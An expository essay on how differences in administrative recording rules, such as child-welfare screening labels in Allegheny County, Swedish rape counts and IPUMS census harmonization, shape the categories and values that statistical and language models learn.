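# How differences in administrative data shape the values a model learns

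## What administrative data is, and in what sense a model has values

Administrative data are records that organisations make to run a service or apply a law, and that people later reuse for statistics, research or training a model. Examples include tax files, hospital discharge codes, court dockets and benefit claims. ADR UK, a British programme that opens government records to researchers, tells its users to expect gaps and inconsistencies because different people collect the data in different ways. Some of the inconsistency comes from carelessness, but some is lawful and deliberate, because each jurisdiction (a country, state, county or agency with its own recording rules) decides what counts as a case and how to count it. A model that learns from such records can learn these rules along with the facts. It may then apply one office's rule, as if it were a general standard, to people whom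 another office would have recorded differently.

### From a report to a label

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, notices that a seven-year-old arrives hungry and goes home to an empty flat. School staff in the state are "mandated reporters", who must report suspected abuse online or by telephone (Pennsylvania Department of Human Services, *Report child abuse or neglect as a mandated reporter*). The teacher now has to fit what they saw into a form. The state's *Report of Suspected Child Abuse* (Pennsylvania Department of Human Services, 2014) has a space for whether the caregiver "adequately" supervises the child and a box to tick if the information is unknown, but it doesn't define "adequately". Another space combines the adults' mental health and criminal history with their employment, money troubles and working utilities.

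County staff then sort the report into one of two legal streams. In 2017, 21 percent of referrals in the county around Pittsburgh were "child protective" and 79 percent were "general protective" (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). The county may dismiss a general protective referral or "screen it in" for investigation. Since 2016, its call screeners have made that choice with the help of a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Screeners check the report with the person who made it, add missing household members, match the names against a data warehouse that links many public services, and generate an AFST score from 1 to 20 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

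The model behind the score was built from older referrals that had gone through the same process. To build its second version, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*) took 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one referral, and attached 451 variables to each. They kept the 45,801 records in which the county had chosen to investigate, and checked whether a court ordered the child's removal from home within the next two years. That yes or no is the label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict.

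The county is concerned with maltreatment, which is a construct, meaning something a record should capture but nobody can observe directly. Andrus and Gilbert (2019), in *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement*, point out that abuse and neglect are hard to confirm outside deaths and near-deaths, and that court placements supply far more cases to train on. Placement is therefore a proxy label, one that stands in for the construct.

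A measurement convention is the rule that turns a case into a recorded category or number. The convention behind the Allegheny label has a definition (removal from home, whatever else happened to the child), a threshold (a judge's order), a unit of count (a child on a referral, so the 82,211 records describe 46,507 children), a time limit (two years) and a source (the child protection system's own files). Changing any part gives some of the same families a different label. *Thirty-three myths and misconceptions about population data* (Christen and Schnell, 2023) gives a simple example from the pandemic. A database can date a COVID-19 infection by first symptoms, swab or diagnosis, and each choice produces different daily totals.

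Conventions also change within a single office. Between the first and second versions of the AFST, the definitions of behavioural health diagnoses changed in the county's source systems. Vaithianathan and colleagues had no information for converting the old categories into the new ones, so they dropped most of those variables. The problem is larger across jurisdictions. The Annie E. Casey Foundation cautions users of its child welfare figures that legal definitions of maltreatment vary between American states. Each state also has to map its own system onto a common structure before its cases can enter the federal file, the Children's Bureau's *National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) Child File, FFY 2024* (2026).

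### How training uses data

In supervised training, developers give a program many cases with their labels. The program predicts each label, compares the prediction with the recorded answer, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to shrink the difference. The AFST team used a form of regression that discards weak predictors, and it kept 126 of the 451 variables. Developers then test the model on cases they held back. On a common measure, which compares pairs of cases, the AFST model gave a child whom a court later removed a higher score than one whom it did not about 76 percent of the time. Because the test uses the same label as the training, a good result is evidence that the model predicts placements well, but it cannot reveal a gap between placement and maltreatment.

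In pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, with the actual next piece as the correct answer. The model encounters official categories in the prose and tables of these documents, which include statutes, agency guidance, and news stories that give the unemployment rate but not the rule for who counts as unemployed.

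Training on human feedback comes later. Usually, people compare two answers from the model and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Some methods skip the second model, and others have an AI system compare the answers using written principles. Administrative records seldom enter this stage directly, but a rating sheet resembles an official form, with categories, instructions for hard cases, and a rule for when two raters disagree.

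### Constructs as things to test

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for the gap between maltreatment and placement, and Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought it to machine learning. To operationalize a construct, in their account, is to link it to things one can observe by means of a measurement model. That link always contains assumptions, and the assumptions are open to testing. Their simplest case is height. If h is a person's true height, the nth reading is

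ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on h. If the heights come from dating profiles, it does not, because men overstate theirs more often than women and by more. The same logic should hold for an office's recording rule: where every clerk follows it, it pushes all the records the same way, and collecting more of them does not average it out.

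Jacobs and Wallach divide the testing into two parts. One is reliability, which is roughly precision, or whether similar inputs give similar outputs. Their administrative example is the British benefit Universal Credit, which counted income over a one-month window starting when a person claimed. Someone paid on March 30 and April 29 could have both monthly wages fall into one window and appear to earn double, even though the wage had not changed. A check with different starting dates would have exposed the fault.

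Validity is roughly freedom from bias, and it comes in degrees. Some questions about validity concern what the measurements mean: whether they look plausible, cover the whole construct, agree with established measures of it, or accidentally capture some other construct. Others concern how the measurements are used: whether they predict related things outside the model, whether they support known hypotheses, and what happens when people act on them.

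These questions arose in the development of the AFST. Its first version also predicted whether a family that the county had screened out would be reported again. Vaithianathan and colleagues abandoned that label partly because it failed on plausibility, since high scores could reflect custody disputes in which the same complaint is made repeatedly. They also concede that true maltreatment rates are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine", and that a model of placements may be predicting how the system responds rather than what happens to children. They therefore compared the scores with hospital records, which come from outside the system. Children on high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury, which is evidence that the score tracks something beyond the agency's habits. The relation was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89).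 Cancer served as a placebo, since maltreatment should not cause it. Across all children, the link between the score and cancer visits was too weak to distinguish from chance, but among non-Black children the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high, a difference larger than the margin of error. The placebo test therefore does not fully support the developers' conclusion that the tool identifies risk of abuse-related injuries only.

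Agreement with a similar tool would add little. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, two scores that predict reoffending from arrests can agree because both treat arrest as crime. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another American county, used a model that, like Allegheny's, predicts removal within two years. The model was trained on about 500,000 child-referrals from that county and others in its state, and it predicts removal slightly better than Allegheny's does.

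On this account, the most common mistake is to confuse the construct with its operationalization. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public description of its tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the "likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". According to the methodology, the score estimates the likelihood of a court-ordered removal, but a child can suffer harm that never reaches a court.

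### Agreeing first, measuring afterwards

Alain Desrosières, a statistician at the French national statistics office who became a historian of statistics, argues in *Pour une sociologie historique de la quantification* (2008) that to quantify is first to agree on a convention and then to measure. The Eiffel Tower has a height before anyone measures it, but intelligence and public opinion had no number until people had negotiated what to treat as equivalent, how to code it and how to calculate. Measurement in the strict sense is the orderly application of that agreement. He compares this to the urn in probability textbooks, where somebody has decided which balls go in and what to call their colours before anyone draws one.

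Once the procedure becomes routine, people forget the agreement and take the number for the thing itself, until some controversy makes them question it again. Desrosières (2011), in *The Economics of Convention and Statistics*, recounts how French statisticians in the 1970s looked back at their classification of industries, which had sorted firms first by raw material, then by production technique, then by the use of the product. He also describes a circle that anyone who trains models should recognise. Collective wage agreements fix certain job categories, statisticians use them in surveys, and analysts then "rediscover" in the survey data the management scheme that the agreements had put there.

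His view differs somewhat from that of Jacobs and Wallach, who want to know whether a measurement is right. He regards the question of how well a statistic reflects reality as a misleading shortcut, because the statistic helps to remake that reality. Both views are partly right about child neglect. A broken arm is broken whatever the county writes down, so the hospital check can test the county's record. But whether leaving a seven-year-old alone in a flat for two hours is neglect depends on what people have agreed to call neglect, and no further measurement will settle it. Jacobs and Wallach come close to this view when they say that disputes over a contested construct are disputes about values, and that people should conduct them openly as such.

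### Three meanings of a model's "values"

A model's values can mean its ranking, its standard for what is normal, or its stated opinions, none of which requires the model to want anything.

A ranking is the order in which a score places cases. The AFST places a family at 20 above a family at 5, and people act on that order. Under the county's 2024 rules, a score of 18 or more with a child under 16 in the household makes investigation the default, which a supervisor can override. The order also depends on the time horizon. *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts the tool's long-term view with child welfare workers' focus on whether the child is safe now. The label therefore defines "worse" differently from how a worker taking a call would. Evidence on ranking comes from experiments that train one kind of model on the same cases with different labels, studies of health cost as a stand-in for medical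 need, and studies of what happens when developers pool the preferences of people who disagree.

A standard of normality is the rule a model applies when nobody has specified one. If a user asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give, without naming a country, and the chatbot gives the Californian answer, it has treated California's rule as the normal one. Such a standard is an implicit norm if nobody chose or stated it for the model. Evidence of these standards comes from tests that leave the country out of the question, and from data-cleaning methods that flag a label as a mistake when it may simply follow another office's rule.

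A language model's stated opinions are what it writes when someone asks it what is right. Questionnaires measure these opinions, and written principles for a model's conduct address them most directly. The AFST has no stated opinions because it outputs only a number.

The three can differ within the same model. A language model could write that poverty alone is not neglect, yet put families with long benefit histories at the top when it sorts case files. Checking only its questionnaire answers or only its sorting would miss the difference.

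### When a recording rule carries a value

A rule for recording cases can express a value because it determines who counts as poor, neglected or ill, and so who gets help or a visit from an investigator. If a county records every hungry child as neglected, it treats a lack of money as a failing of the parents. If it records neglect only when the parents could have provided food and did not, it takes a different view of what parents owe their children. A model trained on either county's files would receive only the recorded decision about each child, not the rule used to make it.

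The choice of which records to use raises the same issue. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports an argument by Gerchick and colleagues that appearing in the files of public programmes may indicate poverty more than danger, so the AFST, whose score is built on those files, directs extra scrutiny at the poor. The tool's creators answer that using the data may be justified because it makes prediction more accurate. The dispute is about whether accuracy in predicting placements justifies watching some families more closely, so more accuracy would not end it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research concluding that the developers' design decisions function as policy choices made without democratic oversight.

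But a rule may also reflect only budget or habit. Andrus and Gilbert suggest that the agency's monthly finances may influence what it does with a family, though they offer no data on how often. If they are right, some labels reflect the agency's finances. A model would learn from those labels as it does from the rest, and they could affect a family's score as much as if someone had intended it.

The second version of the AFST contains both kinds of change. Its developers dropped the prediction of repeat reports partly because it over-represented Black children and had only a weak link to serious abuse, which is a judgement about what the score should track. They also dropped records of cash welfare and food assistance. Vaithianathan and colleagues attribute this to changes in the benefits data over time, which meant it no longer matched the data behind the first version, rather than to critics'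 complaint about poverty.

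## How official definitions differ between places

Pennsylvania's two legal streams also affect the federal data on child maltreatment, which exclude the state's general protective cases, those involving less serious neglect. In 2024 the state received 176,496 general protective reports and 41,070 child protective ones, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a review of the federal figures by a blog critical of the current push to scale back child protection. The federal data therefore omit about four fifths of the state's reports. USAFacts' *How many children experience abuse or neglect in the US* puts Pennsylvania's rate of child victims in 2023 at 1.7 per 1,000 children, the second lowest in the country, and Massachusetts's at 16.2. Because of the omitted reports, these rates don't show that children in Pennsylvania are nearly ten times safer.

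### Kinds of difference

Aebi, in *Measuring the Influence of Statistical Counting Rules on Cross-National Differences*, groups the reasons why crime figures differ between countries into law, counting rules and substance. Substance covers how much crime there is, how readily people report it and how readily police record it. The scheme comes from Von Hofer's *Crime Statistics as Constructs* (2000). For administrative data in general, it helps to consider each part of a measurement convention separately, and also to consider what brings a case to an office.

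The most familiar differences are in what a category includes, and they affect race, ethnicity and marital status as much as crime. In some American states, a newborn exposed to drugs in the womb can be recorded as a victim of physical abuse. *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals*, a study of doctors' reports, left out West Virginia, Michigan, Ohio and Nevada because of concerns about their reporting, but it probably still includes such cases from other states.

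The standard of proof for confirming an allegation can change even when the definition of abuse or neglect does not. New York used to confirm an allegation on "some credible evidence" and now requires "a fair preponderance of the evidence". An investigator with the same evidence may now have to reach the opposite finding.

Aebi illustrates differences in the unit of count with a gang of ten that robs a bank. Under the rules in force in 2003, most European countries counted this as one offence, but Greece, Hungary, Romania and Switzerland counted it as ten. Countries also differed in when they recorded an offence. Of the forty he covered, twenty recorded it when someone reported it, ten after the police had finished investigating, and ten at some point in between. If a man falsely reports a stolen car, a country that records at once counts both the theft that never happened and the false report,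 while a country that waits for the investigation to finish counts only the false report.

The same act can be recorded differently depending on who handles the case. A research team that has worked with Michigan's prison records for over a decade describes an example in *On the promises and pitfalls of administrative data*, published by Springer Nature Communities. When people on parole committed lower-level crimes, staff often returned them to prison for violating parole, which was easier than prosecution and needed less proof. The database then shows a parole violation instead of a new crime. A measure of reoffending that counts only new crimes will miss these cases.

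Finally, someone has to report the case to the office. Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous calls to their child abuse hotlines shortly before the 2024 federal reporting year. Referrals then fell by about 6 percent in Texas and 10 percent in Arkansas, though other changes may have contributed. Conversely, Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* that heavy policing of a neighbourhood may generate more hotline calls without any more abuse.

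Aebi asked six questions about counting rules and found 26 different sets of answers among forty countries, with no set shared by more than four. The rules did not follow culture or geography. The Scandinavian countries, for example, did not all count the same way.

### Reported rape in Sweden

Rape rates recorded by European police in 2021 ranged from under one per 100,000 people to almost 120 in England and Wales, with an average of nearly 22, according to the *European Sourcebook of Crime and Criminal Justice Statistics 2024* (Aebi, Caneppele and colleagues, 2024). Between 2013 and 2017, Sweden and England and Wales had the highest rates. Sweden's high rate raised so many questions that its national crime prevention council, Brå, investigated how much of it was due to the country's official rules.

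Several rules raise Sweden's count of recorded rapes. Many European countries required violence for an act to be rape, but in about 40 percent of the rapes of women reported in Sweden in 2016, the offender used no violence and exploited a vulnerable state such as heavy intoxication. Swedish police record every reported rape, even if they later find that no crime occurred. They also count repeated rapes within a relationship separately. Under the 2003 rules that Aebi describes, Germany recorded offences only after investigation and counted repeated offences against one victim as one. A woman who reported ten rapes by her husband would have added ten to the Swedish total and one to the German total.

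Unlike those of most countries, Swedish statistics are detailed enough for analysts to adjust for some of these differences. Brå's *Difficult to compare rape statistics in European countries* (2020) recalculated the Swedish figures as if German law and counting methods applied. The resulting number of reported rapes was three quarters lower, which moved Sweden from the top of the European table to around the middle.

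The same exercise changed the share of rapes that police clear up even more. In 2017 the official rates were 80 percent in Germany, 57 percent in Denmark, about a third in Norway, 11 percent in Sweden and 3 percent in England and Wales. These rates make German police look about seven times as effective as Swedish police, but some of these countries treat a case as cleared once police have a suspect, while Sweden requires a prosecution. After adjustment, the five average rates for 2013–2017 ranged from 7 to 13 percent, with Sweden and Germany both at 7.

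A survey offers a check from outside police records. In 2012 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights asked women in 27 countries whether anyone had forced them into intercourse since the age of 15 by holding them down or by other violence. Eleven percent of Swedish women said yes, and ten countries fell between 10 and 12 percent. This supports the recalculation, but only for violent rape, because the question covered nothing else. The rules also don't explain all of the difference between countries. Holmberg and Lewenhagen (2020), in *Reported and cleared rapes in Europe*, note that Sweden remains above Spain, Portugal, Poland and Greece in both the survey and the adjusted police figures. More rapes may take place in Sweden, or Swedish women may be more willing to tell police and interviewers about them, but the data don't show which.

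Sweden widened its definition again in July 2018, when sex without consent became rape even without violence, threats or a vulnerable victim. *Application and consequences of the consent law* (Holmberg, 2025) compared a sample of reports from 2016 with one from 2022–2023 and found that the newly covered cases made up about a third of the later reports and accounted for the entire increase. Reports of violent rape had, if anything, fallen slightly. The legal change may not be the only cause of the increase, however, because reports had begun to rise before it. The public's idea of rape may already have been widening, and the law may have partly caught up with it.

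Differences in counting do not explain all national differences in crime rates. Aebi compared average crime rates in countries that record a crime when it is first reported with rates in countries that record it after investigation. The first group had much higher rates of robbery and assault, as he expected, although its total recorded crime was only 2 percent higher. But it also had more completed homicides. Because a killing leaves a body, the timing of recording should barely affect homicide counts, so this gap suggests that the two groups also differed in actual violence. Aebi accepts that his comparison cannot rule this out.

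### Child neglect in the American states

Federal law sets a minimum definition of child abuse and neglect. As quoted in *Family and partner interpersonal violence among American Indians/Alaska Natives*, it covers acts or failures to act by a parent or caretaker that cause death, serious harm or sexual abuse, or that create an imminent risk of serious harm. States may adopt broader definitions, and they decide what "serious" and "imminent" mean in practice. Texas now finds neglect only if the parent showed "blatant disregard" for the consequences and the child was harmed or in immediate danger. A state that doesn't require blatant disregard could find neglect where Texas would not, such as when an exhausted parent misjudged a risk.

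A state "substantiates" a report when its investigators conclude that the evidence supports it, and the child is then counted as a victim in the federal data. States substantiate between 5 and 45 percent of reports, according to research cited in *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine State Child Maltreatment Policies* (Luo, Epstein and colleagues, 2026). In 2024 the number of victims per 1,000 children ranged from 1.2 in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, with a national rate of 7.2. Neglect accounts for nearly two thirds of victims, so differences in how states treat it strongly affect the totals.

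Some of the variation arises before anyone judges the evidence. Hotline staff nationally accepted 57.6 percent of referrals in 2017 and 47.1 percent in 2024. Many states also send lower-risk families to an "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family and offers services but makes no finding. The federal count does not include those children as victims, even if they were abused or neglected.

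Without a recalculation like Brå's, the best evidence comes from states that changed their policies. Luo and colleagues summarise research that found 24 percent fewer substantiated reports where states adopted both alternative response and a higher standard of proof, with each contributing about half. That is a large effect for two procedural changes, but it is small compared with the gap between states. If Maine's rate fell by 24 percent, it would be 11.7, still almost ten times New Jersey's. Other rules and real differences between families must each explain some of the remaining gap, but this evidence does not show how much each contributes.

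Luo and colleagues' analysis shows how easily the effect of a counting rule can be mistaken for a difference in child safety. They used language models to score 411 policy items in each of 52 jurisdictions, grouped the jurisdictions by policy, and compared the groups' incidence of maltreatment, measured as substantiated or indicated cases. The group with broad definitions, strong reporting duties and more use of alternative response had the lowest incidence, though the differences in incidence between groups were not statistically significant. Alternative response removes children from that count by design, so this group could have had the lowest incidence even if its children were no safer.

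Another reason to be cautious about substantiation as a label is that Child Welfare Monitor cites several studies in which a hotline report predicted later reports and children's development almost as well as a substantiated report did. If that is right, the distinction between "victim" and "unsubstantiated" reflects the child's situation less, and the investigation more, than the words suggest.

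### Infant deaths

In the United States, each state sets its own legal rules for registering births and deaths. *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (National Academies, 2023) describes how standard certificates and decades of cooperation have still produced a nearly uniform national system that captures more than 99 percent of deaths. It took 53 years to bring in every state. Infant deaths are harder to compare between countries, because a death counts as an infant death only if the baby was first counted as a live birth, and countries define live birth differently.

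The World Health Organization counts any newborn that breathes or shows another sign of life as a live birth, however short the pregnancy. The United States follows this rule, but some European countries have required about 22 weeks of pregnancy or a weight of 500 grams. A baby born at 21 weeks who breathes for a few minutes and then dies therefore counts as an infant death in one country's statistics but not in another's.

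Counting a few extremely early births can substantially raise a country's infant mortality rate, because nearly all of these babies die. Suppose a country registers 100,000 live births and 400 infant deaths, a rate of 4.0 per 1,000. If it also registered 100 extremely early births, and all of those babies died, it would have 500 deaths in 100,100 births, and the rate would rise by a quarter to 5.0.

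Excluding the earliest births from both countries' figures would put them under one rule, but differences in registration rules would not explain all of the resulting change in the gap between their infant death rates. If very early births are more common in one country, excluding them also removes more real deaths from that country's figures. Comparing only full-term babies avoids the problem, because a minimum length of pregnancy does not affect whether a country registers them.

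### Poverty

In the European Union, a person is "at risk of poverty" if their household's disposable income, adjusted for its size, is below 60 percent of the national median. The official American measure dates from the early 1960s, when the government economist Mollie Orshansky set poverty thresholds at three times the cost of a minimal diet. The Census Bureau has since raised these thresholds in line with prices, and it compares them with a family's cash income before tax.

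If every income in a country doubled and prices stayed the same, the American poverty rate would fall sharply, but the European rate would not change because its threshold is tied to the median income, which would double too.

Brå removed differences that obscured the comparison of reported rape, but choosing between a poverty line that moves with the median and one that moves only with prices means deciding what poverty is. Applying one rule to both places makes the numbers comparable but doesn't show which rule to use.

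The Census Bureau also publishes a supplemental poverty measure that counts taxes, food assistance and medical costs, and adjusts for local housing costs. A family can therefore be poor by one measure and not by the other in the same year.

### Telling a rule from a population and from a mistake

Records alone seldom show why two places differ. In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City to find districts whose reporting patterns differed from those of otherwise similar districts. An auditor can use the model to find unusual districts, but it cannot show whether people there suffer less crime or report less of it. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues say that would take outside evidence, such as a victim survey.

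A change of rule within one place is often more informative than a comparison between two, since the population stays nearly the same. It also changes the counts in neighbouring categories. Brå's *Sexual offences* describes how the count for "sexual exploitation" fell and the count for "rape" rose when Sweden moved some acts from the first category to the second in 2005. Child Welfare Monitor looked for a similar shift in the American data. If stricter standards of proof were behind the national fall in victims, the share of children with unsubstantiated reports should have grown, but it was 56.3 percent in 2018 and 56.2 percent in 2024. That casts some doubt on the explanation New York and Texas gave for their own declines, though national shares could hide a shift in two states.

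An office makes an error when it departs from the convention it means to follow. Maryland sent the federal government a count of child deaths it had investigated for maltreatment, when it should have sent only confirmed ones. Because it did this for years, the numbers were consistent and seemed to follow a convention, like any other state's. According to an earlier Child Welfare Monitor post, a reporter noticed that Maryland's figure was the second-highest in the country, and officials checked it and lowered the count from 83 to 46. Texas also reported fewer deaths, but partly because it was correctly applying its new definition of neglect. Statistical tests for mislabelled cases look for labels that don't fit the pattern, so they would have had trouble detecting Maryland's error, which was consistent.

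Often the only way to learn why official figures differ between places is to ask the officials who report them. Vermont receives 169.1 child welfare referrals per 1,000 children, the highest rate in the country, and its officials explained that the hotline also takes calls about truancy and juvenile delinquency. Hawaii has the lowest rate, 19.2, and submits no commentary, so outsiders don't know why. In the European Sourcebook, Denmark recorded 286 thefts per 100,000 people in 2021 and Sweden recorded 3,670, though both countries stated that they had followed the standard definition. The table doesn't show whether Denmark has less theft, counts it differently or submitted a wrong number.

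### Judgements and accidents

Some of these rules express a view of what matters. Sweden's consent law treats the violation of a person's will as the core of rape, whereas older laws required force. A poverty line tied to the median defines poverty as having much less than the people around you. The standard of proof in a neglect case balances the harm of wrongly labelling a parent neglectful against the harm of missing a child in danger. Definitions of neglect also differ in whether they focus on the caregiver's conduct or the child's experience. A systematic review, *Establishing the international prevalence of self-reported child maltreatment*, cites critics who say that such definitions impose middle-class values on poorer families.

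Other differences are accidents of organisation. Vermont gave two services the same telephone number, without deciding that truancy is a form of maltreatment. Michigan's parole staff used the easier procedure. Orshansky's multiplier was based on what American families spent on food in the 1950s, and it is still used even though food now takes a much smaller share of their budgets.

The reasons for many rules are harder to identify. In 2003, when a woman reported that her husband had beaten her ten times in six months, eighteen European countries recorded a single offence and seventeen recorded more than one. Statisticians may have chosen either rule for convenience, but under the first rule a woman beaten ten times adds no more to the total than a woman beaten once.

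## How census harmonization reconciles categories, and what it loses

Brå could recalculate Sweden's rape figures under German rules because Swedish statistics are unusually detailed. Most researchers who compare countries have only the recorded categories, so they recode them into one common set, which statisticians call harmonization. They have done this most thoroughly with censuses. Governments take a census to count people rather than to run a service, but census categories often reappear on administrative forms. The American federal standard for recording race, for example, applies to both.

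IPUMS International, a project at the University of Minnesota, harmonizes census microdata, which are records of individual people rather than published totals. *Building Research Infrastructure for Harmonized International Census Microdata* (Sobek and Cleveland, 2020) describes it as the world's largest such collection open to researchers. By 2020 it held more than 370 censuses, with records on over a billion people.

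### From national codes to common codes

Staff first work on each census separately. They list every code in the file, translate its label into English and count how many people have it, which reveals undocumented codes. In one Spanish-language census, twelve people had a marital status of 7, 8 or 9, which had no labels, so the staff changed all twelve to "unknown". They also check who had to answer each question, because a comparison of child labour goes wrong if one census asks only people aged 15 and over about employment and another also asks younger people.

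This produces a cleaned version of each country's own categories, which IPUMS calls "source variables" and lets users download. In 2020 IPUMS had about 40,000 source variables and about 1,700 harmonized variables.

The staff then link each source variable to the wording of the census question, because a label alone seldom makes clear what a category means. Esteve and Sobek (2002) explain in *Challenges and Methods of International Census Harmonization* that when documents conflicted, the team trusted the questionnaire most, since people had it in mind as they answered.

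Next, a researcher fills in a correspondence table with a column for each census's codes and a row for each meaning. The researcher puts every national code in the row that fits it, adding a row if none does, and the software gives everything in a row the same common code. The researcher also writes notes on differences that codes cannot capture. For instance, most censuses in the first release asked about work on census day or in a particular week, but Vietnam's asked about the whole previous year.

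Where censuses draw different distinctions, IPUMS uses composite codes. The first digits give the information that all the censuses share, and later digits add detail that only some of them have. IPUMS International's *Harmonization* describes the aim as simplifying the data "while losing no meaningful information".

### Marital status, digit by digit

The project's first release, in 2002, covered 21 censuses from Colombia, France, Kenya, Mexico, the United States and Vietnam. This is the core of its marital status code, as Esteve and Sobek set it out:

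| Code | Meaning | Censuses with this category |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Single, never married | All |
| 210 | Married, type not specified | All except Mexico's |
| 211–213 | Married by civil ceremony, religious ceremony or both | Mexico's |
| 214 | Polygamous marriage | Kenya's |
| 220 | Consensual union | Colombia's and Mexico's |
| 310 | Separated or divorced, not distinguished | Colombia's from 1973 on |
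| 320 | Separated | Colombia's of 1964, Mexico's from 1970 on, and all Kenyan, American and Vietnamese ones |
| 330 | Divorced | All except Colombia's |
| 340–344 | Married, spouse absent | All |
| 400 | Widowed | All |

The first digit has four values because the censuses do not consistently distinguish more categories. Colombia's later censuses put separated and divorced people in one category, so the first digit cannot distinguish the two groups across all censuses.

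IPUMS also offers the first digit as a separate variable, which is all many researchers need. They see the same code, 2, for a Mexican couple who married in church, a Kenyan man with two wives, and a Colombian couple in a consensual union, who live together as partners but haven't married.

The last case causes a worse problem than missing detail. Only the Colombian and Mexican censuses have a code for consensual unions, but unmarried couples lived together in the other countries too. An American who did so, and had never married, would ordinarily appear as single, so the same living arrangement is coded 2 in Colombia and 1 in the United States. Researchers can use the second digit to exclude consensual unions and compare formal marriages, but those who have only the first digit may conclude that Colombians marry more than they do.

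The Spanish-language census with the unexplained codes asked about marital status and consensual unions in separate questions. In its file, 46,122 people were married and 36,352 were in a consensual union. Counting both groups as "in union" could give a total nearly 80 percent higher than counting only married people.

The first digit also groups married people whose spouse is absent with the divorced, probably for a practical reason. The French censuses have no code for separated people, so a separated woman who was still legally married may appear in the file as "married, spouse absent", the same as a woman whose husband was working in another city. Grouping both with the divorced makes the digit more consistent between countries, but anyone who sees only that digit will mistake a woman whose husband works away for one whose marriage has broken down.

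### Choosing between two definitions

Composite codes preserve detail, but someone still has to decide which first digit a group gets. Kenya's 1999 census counted people as unemployed if they were not working simply because there was no work, and its instructions called them "discouraged" workers. IPUMS followed the international standard, which counts people as unemployed only if they are actively looking for a job, so it moved the discouraged workers from "unemployed" to "not in the labour force".

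Both definitions are defensible. The international one counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Kenya's also includes discouraged workers, who are not looking because there are no jobs. This suits a country with a small paid-labour sector, where looking for a job may be pointless. Moving discouraged workers out of the unemployed category made Kenya's figures comparable with other countries' but lowered its unemployment count. The later digits of the code still identify these workers, so an analyst who knows about those digits can add them back.

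In another case, the team gave up some comparability. Vietnam's 1999 census put more distant relatives and people unrelated to the household head into one category. A fully comparable first digit would have hidden the distinction between these two groups in every other country's data, so Esteve and Sobek left the Vietnamese code incompatible "in order not to inconvenience the majority of users". That seems sensible, but people who study Vietnam have to notice the difference themselves. For occupation, the team could not find a workable composite code that kept all the information, and it also supplied each country's original codes.

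### Why race and ethnicity resist

A composite code works when each detailed category falls wholly inside one broad category. For example, "separated" and "divorced" both fit inside "separated or divorced". But racial categories from different countries often overlap only partly.

In the census round of 1995 to 2004, Brazil asked people for their "colour or race" and offered five answers: *branca* (white), *preta* (black or dark brown), *parda* (brown or light brown), *amarela* (yellow) and *indígena* (indigenous). The American form had no brown category, so some people who chose *parda* would probably have chosen black on it, and others white. A first digit valid for both countries would have to put white, brown and black together, because any line between them would split the *parda* group. Sobek and Cleveland write that some overlapping categories "defy harmonization without extreme aggregation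 and loss of detail".

Countries also ask about different things. Of 138 national censuses from that round, 87 asked about ethnicity in some form. Forty-nine used the word "ethnic" or "ethnicity", 20 asked about "nationality" in the sense of descent rather than citizenship, and 13 asked about race. Eleven of those 13 were from former slaveholding societies in the Americas or their territories. Mexico asked whether a person belonged to an indigenous group, and Guatemala listed 22 such groups. France did not ask about ethnicity because it has rejected official ethnic categories in the name of national unity.

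Censuses also record mixed descent differently. Canada let people choose several groups, while Jamaica offered a single "mixed" category. A researcher can recode Canadian answers that name several groups as "mixed", but cannot tell from a Jamaican answer of "mixed" which groups the person had in mind.

In its 1998 guidance, the United Nations said it could not recommend international criteria for ethnicity because the relevant groups depend on each country's circumstances. But one can argue that ethnicity, race and nationality in the ethnic sense all refer to descent from some community, which gives statisticians a shared concept. That concept might help them write better questions for future censuses, but they still would not know which American category fits a Brazilian who has already answered *parda*.

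Even within one country, the same people answer differently when the form changes. *The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) cites a 2015 US Census Bureau test in which about 70 percent of Hispanics chose Hispanic alone when a single question listed it alongside white and black, but about half identified as white alone when the form asked about Hispanic origin and race separately. A correspondence table cannot convert one set of answers into the other, because a person's answer on one form does not show what they would have chosen on the other.

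### The multiracial count in the 2020 US census

The multiracial share of the population was 3.4 percent in the 2019 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, and 10.2 percent in the 2020 census. The census count of multiracial people had risen by 276 percent since 2010, and newspapers reported a "multiracial boom".

The Bureau had made two changes. For the first time, the census form asked people who ticked white or black to write in their origins. A computer program then compared up to six of each person's origins with the boxes they had ticked. If it classed an origin under another race, it added that race to the person's record.

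The program treated Latin American origins as belonging to none of the listed races, so someone who ticked only white and wrote "Argentina" was recorded as white and "some other race". It treated African origins as black, so a white South African who wrote "South Africa" was recorded as white and black. Someone who ticked white and wrote "Cherokee" next to "English" and "German" was recorded as white and American Indian. The program also recorded people as Hispanic if they wrote a Latin American origin, even if they had answered elsewhere on the form that they were not.

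Starr and Pao argue that these changes, rather than a change in the population, produced most of the increase. One piece of evidence is that the multiracial count rose most among people aged 65 and over, by almost 700 percent. If more multiracial births or new ideas about identity had caused the rise, it should have been steepest among the young, as it was between 2000 and 2010.

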